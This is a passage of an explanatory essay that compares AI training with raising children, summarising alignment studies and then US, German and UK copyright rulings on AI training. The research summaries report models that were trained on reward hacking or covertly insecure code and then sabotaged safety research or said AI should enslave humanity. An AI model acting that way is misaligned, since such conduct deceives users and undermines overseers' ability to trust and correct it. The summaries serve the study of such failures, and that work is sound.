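The main objection is that children are born with social drives. Praise works on a child because she already wants approval, and seeing a friend cry upsets her before anyone has explained why it should. Byrnes thinks our most cherished values ultimately come from these drives. A developer who reproduced a loving upbringing but left out the drives might get a very different result.

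Studies of twins support the objection. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) examined seven-year-olds whose teachers said they showed unusually little guilt or empathy, and estimated that genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between these children and others. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined half a century of twin studies and found that, across thousands of traits, genes explained about 49 percent of the differences between people, and the environment that twins share explained about 17 percent. These studies show that children with similar upbringings can become quite different people, because of factors that a model's developers would have to supply themselves. They don't show that upbringing has no effect, because they compare children raised in ordinary homes.

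The objection is strongest against an AI that learns mainly from reward, which is the kind Byrnes expects. A language model instead learns to predict text, nearly all of it written by people with social drives. The model can therefore learn how a kind person would respond without having the drives that make people kind. This may be enough to produce good behaviour in familiar situations. It is less clear how the model would behave in situations that no writer has described, where a person would fall back on those drives.

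A model may not need a good person's values to be safe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* challenges a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith's approach is to control both what AI systems want and what they can do, well enough for people to use their work. Parents hope for more, because their children will eventually live without supervision.

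In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues changed the text that a small model learned from. They filtered out harmful material or rewrote it with explanations, and added examples of refusals and a collection they called moral education. Attempts to get harmful answers from the model succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for a model with ordinary pretraining.

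In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that differed in how it portrayed AI, then asked them how an AI should act in various situations. The standard model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding stories and articles in which AI behaves well reduced this to 9 percent, while adding ones in which it behaves badly made the results somewhat worse. The effects shrank after post-training but did not disappear.

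These results resemble the effects of a good upbringing, but some details don't fit the comparison. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, so the earliest material had no special importance. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) found that sheltering a model can be counterproductive. When they included more text from an abusive internet forum in pretraining, the model formed a more distinct internal representation of abusive language. This made abusive language easier to suppress afterwards, with less damage to the model's other abilities.

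Later training can also undo a model's good behaviour surprisingly quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave alarming answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humanity. A month of writing sloppy code would not change a well-brought-up programmer's values in this way.

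The effect of training a model on bad behaviour also depended on the apparent reason for that behaviour. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model's other answers stayed normal. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research in tests. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Children are similar in this respect, since a child who lies in a game of bluff doesn't usually become a liar. One simple explanation for the model's behaviour is that text about people who cheat in secret tends to describe other bad conduct too, so learning one makes the rest more likely.

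The experiments show directly that developers can influence a model's conduct through its training data, so that claim doesn't depend on the comparison with children. A good upbringing is so valuable in people because the values it instills last, but the experiments give much less support to the hope that values instilled early in a model will last. They also measure mainly what models say and do in tests, whereas a parent learns what a child is like over many years, including from what she does when she thinks nobody is watching.

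### Schoolchildren in the copyright cases

In the United States, copying a copyrighted work without permission can be lawful if it is "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. AI companies copy millions of books to train their models, and one of their defences is that a model learns from books much as a reader does.

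In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. They did not claim that Claude had given any user a copy of their work, but they argued, among other things, that it would produce a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works." He held that copyright law doesn't protect authors from that sort of competition. He also wrote that people read books, remember them and draw on them in their own writing for the rest of their lives, and that making them pay each time would be unthinkable.

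Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He did not extend this to the more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to settle that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed his reasoning about training.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He wrote that, in its market effects, teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He thought the harm from such competition, called market dilution, would often make unlicensed training unlawful, though it would depend on the type of book. Large numbers of AI-written romances might badly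 hurt a typical romance novelist but have little effect on a famous writer's sales.

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the 13 authors who sued it offered no meaningful evidence that dilution had harmed them. He and Alsup agreed that training a model is a highly "transformative" use, meaning it serves a very different purpose from the books. Their disagreement about schoolchildren therefore concerned only the fourth factor and did not change the result of either case. It could decide a later case if the authors bring better evidence.

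Alsup's comparison holds only if a model competes with authors in the same way as people who learned from their books. In one respect it does, because both a pupil and a model can compete with a book without copying it. The law has also never treated the number of educated people as a wrong to existing authors, even though universal schooling must have greatly increased the number of books.

But a model can produce far more competing work than a schoolchild can. At the speed of an ordinary commercial model, one instance could write the 100,000 words of a novel in about 28 minutes, or nearly 19,000 novels in a year, and an operator can run thousands of instances. Each schoolchild needs years of teaching and may write one book in a lifetime, or none. If people are allowed to learn freely from books partly because each reader adds only a little competition, that reason doesn't apply to models.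 In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference. Chhabria was right that the comparison cannot settle the question of market harm, but that doesn't mean the harm is large, since readers may not want most of those novels.

The US Copyright Office criticised the comparison more broadly in its May 2025 report on AI training, released a few weeks before the two rulings. It gave two main reasons. First, people don't have an unlimited right to copy in order to learn. A student who photocopied every book in a library could not defend herself by saying she wanted an education. Second, people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their personalities and histories, whereas training begins with perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. The Office supported the theory of market dilution but acknowledged that it was "uncharted territory".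 The report does not bind the courts.

The first reason is stronger because it holds even if models learn exactly as people do. It is consistent with the result in *Bartz*, since a person who wants to learn from a book normally has to buy or borrow it first. The second reason mixes two separate facts. A company makes exact copies of books to train on them, but the trained model retains only faint traces of most of them, as a reader does. In *Kadrey*, the authors' expert could not get Meta's model to reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books.

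Some works do survive in the weights almost intact, however, and courts outside the United States have had to decide whether the weights then contain copies. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated the memorised lyrics in the weights as copies under copyright law. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, since its weights did not store them. A person who knows a song by heart has not made an unlawful copy, but nobody can duplicate her memory and distribute it as a file, as they can with a model's weights.

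*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first American appeal on AI training to reach oral argument, concerns a legal search tool that a start-up trained on a rival's summaries of court decisions. A trial judge ruled in February 2025 that the start-up had no fair use defence, and the Third Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case in December 2025. The tool found existing documents and did not write new ones, so the case does not directly test whether a model that writes competes with authors in the same way as a person who learned to write at school.
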